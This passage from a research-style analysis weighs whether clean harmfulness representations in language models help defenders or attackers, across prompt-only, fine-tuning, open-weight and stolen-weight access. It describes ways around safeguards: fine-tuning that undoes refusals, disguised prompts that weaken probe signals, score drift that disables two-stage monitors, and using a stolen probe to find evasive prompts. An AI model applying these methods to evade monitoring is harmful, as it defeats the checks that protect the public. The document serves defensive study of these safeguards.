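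The same paper proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this kind of protection. If the defender multiplies the scale of the weights by M, an attacker using a model k times as large can reduce the multiplier to the kth root of M. With M = 10,000 and k = 4, it falls to 10. The result covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. The attacker's costs rise with the size of the model but stay far below the cost of pretraining it again.

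A safeguard that only delays its own failure is more useful when nobody is trying to defeat it. People who adapt open models for ordinary purposes often weaken refusals by accident, and they have no reason to keep training until the safeguard fails. Hossain and colleagues simulated something close to this with a short attack in which only a small part of the data was harmful. After tuning, Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama base model. CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking, reduced average harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26. Against malicious attacks, the same model scored 0.85 with or without CRL.

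## How does the answer change with access to the model?

How much a clean representation helps attackers or defenders depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker needs the weights, or a service that trains on customers' examples, to fine-tune a model on harmful data. Most users of the leading closed models can only type prompts, while the developer can read and edit every activation.

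### Prompts only: probes in deployed models

Developers of closed models have begun to use their access to activations against misuse. Anthropic introduced six cybersecurity probes with its model Claude Opus 4.6, and Fortune (2026) reported that they monitor the model's internal activity as it responds. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

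1. A linear probe reads activations from every layer as the model writes. It averages its score over recent tokens, so a single odd word doesn't set it off.
2. If the score passes a cut-off, a separate language model reads the exchange. The system combines the two scores and decides whether to block the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, so at most that share were false alarms. By comparison, an early version of these safeguards refused 0.38% of queries. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a separate classifier on all traffic.

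The probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to get around the safeguards, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. The probe did almost as well as the separate classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, which suggests that no single layer holds all the useful information about harm.

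People hired to attack the full new system made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. In Anthropic's previous system, 695,000 attempts exposed 13. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would expose 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is clearly cheaper, but there is weaker evidence that it is also harder to beat.

### Attacks on computer systems

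*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that led to probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. The table compares two probes from the paper with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor. The simple probe is linear and averages its score over the whole prompt. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

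| Test prompts | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Conversations about security | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
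| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known adversarial prompts | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Newly disguised requests | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 99,900 harmless ones score −1, the average is about −0.99, which looks harmless. The highest average over ten consecutive tokens is still 5. Another linear probe, which used the highest moving average, missed 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. These false alarms could happen if the direction for cyber misuse overlaps with the direction for security work in general. If so, a cleaner representation would help the defender.

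When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than detected attacks. If a million ordinary short prompts included 100 attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. It therefore makes sense to use a probe to choose which prompts to check more closely. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margin of error was wide. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

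*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes could beat every prompted language model it tested once the probes' training data included samples from deployment. A company that hosts a model can collect such samples, while an attacker sees only their own conversations.

Anthropic now uses a two-stage system of this kind to guard its most capable models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a test of exploit writing. Flagging took an average of 27 turns, so the model may do some of the work before the safeguards intervene. A less capable model usually answers flagged requests instead.

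Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier trial, because a session can contain many queries. At 0.05% per query, about 4.9% of sessions with 100 unrelated queries would trigger the safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards also cover more subjects, and Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

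After release, a developer that hosts its model can still correct safeguards that block too much or too little. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, then retrained the classifier and reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after one adversarial technique led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Developers of open models cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

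### What adversarial prompts do inside the model

People who can only type prompts can still influence a model's activations. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 kinds of adversarial prompt on seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each kind that worked, they computed an attack vector, the average change it made to the activations at the end of the request. In the four models that were easiest to trick, the average cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, even though the prompts looked very different.

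In most of the models, successful attacks also lowered the cosine between the activations and a harmfulness direction. A lower cosine doesn't necessarily mean a weaker harmfulness signal, because adding unrelated content to an activation also lowers the cosine. For example, if an activation is (3, 4) and harmfulness lies along the first axis, the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. Adding 5 units along the second axis gives (3, 9) and lowers the cosine to about 0.32, but the harmfulness component is still 3.

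Ball and colleagues' steering experiment is better evidence that the change in harmfulness matters. They subtracted attack vectors, including vectors from other kinds of attack, from the model's activations during attacks that had previously succeeded. They then removed the harmfulness direction from those vectors and repeated the experiment.

| Model | Attacks still succeeding after steering | With harmfulness removed from the vectors |
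|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% |

Removing the harmfulness component took away much of the vectors' effect in three of these models, but hardly any in MPT. The attacks that lowered the harmfulness cosine most were also not the most successful, so attacks must work in other ways too. The direction may also mix recognition of harm with refusal, since adding it made models refuse harmless requests. When Ball and colleagues averaged over the whole request instead of using its end, the drop in the harmfulness cosine was generally smaller.

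An attack that weakens the harmfulness signal could also get past a probe that relies on it. This is a good reason to monitor the answer as well as the prompt. Chua and colleagues found that some disguised requests raised the signal only after the model began to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues' probe monitors both, while Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on inputs.

Disguising a request can also make the answer less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the output. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

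Developers can use attack vectors for defence, but steering against them all the time lowered general knowledge scores by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen. Adding the vectors made models comply with harmful requests, but someone who can only send prompts can't add them directly. There is also little evidence that cleaner representations make prompt attacks easier, since Li and colleagues' automated attack worked about equally well on their unsteered models trained with and without toxic data.

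### A fine-tuning service

The provider of a fine-tuning service can run customers' examples through the model before training and look for ones that strongly activate a harmful direction. It can also monitor such directions during training, because a direction such as Wang and colleagues' toxic persona can become more active before the model visibly misbehaves. The provider can then use steering to keep the model from learning the harmful trait.

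Screening can't catch everything, because harmless data can also undo safeguards. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, ten harmless biology examples largely reversed RMU, and a provider would have no obvious reason to reject them. The provider therefore still has to monitor the model after training.

A provider that hosts the customised copy of its model can still run its probe on it, but the old probe may no longer work properly. Suppose the probe sends any exchange that scores above 0 to a second classifier, and harmful exchanges score 2 on average while harmless ones score −4. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, harmful exchanges now average −1 and most of them pass. The second classifier never sees those exchanges, so a shift in the probe's scores can disable both stages. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that harmful fine-tuning often caused this sort of failure, although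 the probes could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

The provider could fix this by setting a new cut-off for each customised model, or by escalating a fixed percentage of exchanges, chosen by highest score. A fixed percentage would fail if most of a customer's traffic were harmful. At this level of access, a clean direction still helps the provider more than the attacker, unless it also makes harmful fine-tuning much faster, which nobody has tested.

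### Published weights

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without probes, classifiers or steering. A company that hosts an open model can still add a probe at little cost, which protects against misuse by its users. The probe doesn't affect people who run the model privately, so their access to harmful help depends on what the weights contain.

A clean refusal direction is a liability when attackers have the model's weights, because they can remove it with almost no effort. A small set of weights that produce harmful answers is more useful to the developer, who can delete them before release, although a short fine-tuning run can restore much of the behaviour. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data gives more lasting protection and does not depend on finding a clean direction.

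Published weights also limit how long safeguards on closed models can help. If the best open models trailed the best closed ones by six months, probes on a closed model would keep attackers from using a given level of ability for only about six months. After that, attackers could use an open model instead, unless its developer had removed the dangerous abilities from the weights.

### Stolen weights

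Theft puts a closed model in the same position. Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have the same weights, though the public can use Fable 5 and only approved partners can use Mythos 5. The safeguards that separate them are therefore outside the weights, and someone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The stolen weights would still contain any refusals the model had learned, but those may be easy to remove. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the newer versions also share one underlying model.

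A developer could train a separate public model without the dangerous knowledge. Stealing that model would do less harm, but the complete model for approved users and any detachable part that restores the knowledge would still be worth stealing.

Fewer people can steal a model than download one, and a thief still needs enough computing power to run it. But a thief who also took the probe could privately test which prompts get past it, then use them on the hosted model. The developer could easily train a new probe, but the thief could still compute the activations that the new probe reads.

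The table compares what a clean representation offers each side at the four levels of access.

| Attacker's access | Defender's options | Attacker's options | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Probe and steer every conversation, and update safeguards after release | Find prompts that weaken the harmfulness signal indirectly | The defender, clearly |
| Fine-tuning service | Screen examples, watch for drift, steer during training and monitor the result | Submit harmful data, or harmless data that weakens safeguards | Probably the defender, if it recalibrates its probes |
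| Published weights | Filter data or delete harmful abilities before release | Leave out run-time safeguards, steer, remove refusal and fine-tune | The attacker from a clean refusal direction; the defender from harmful abilities it can delete |
| Stolen weights | Protect the weights, and remove abilities that no approved user needs | Do everything possible with published weights, and use any stolen probes or detachable parts | The attacker, if the developer relied on run-time safeguards |
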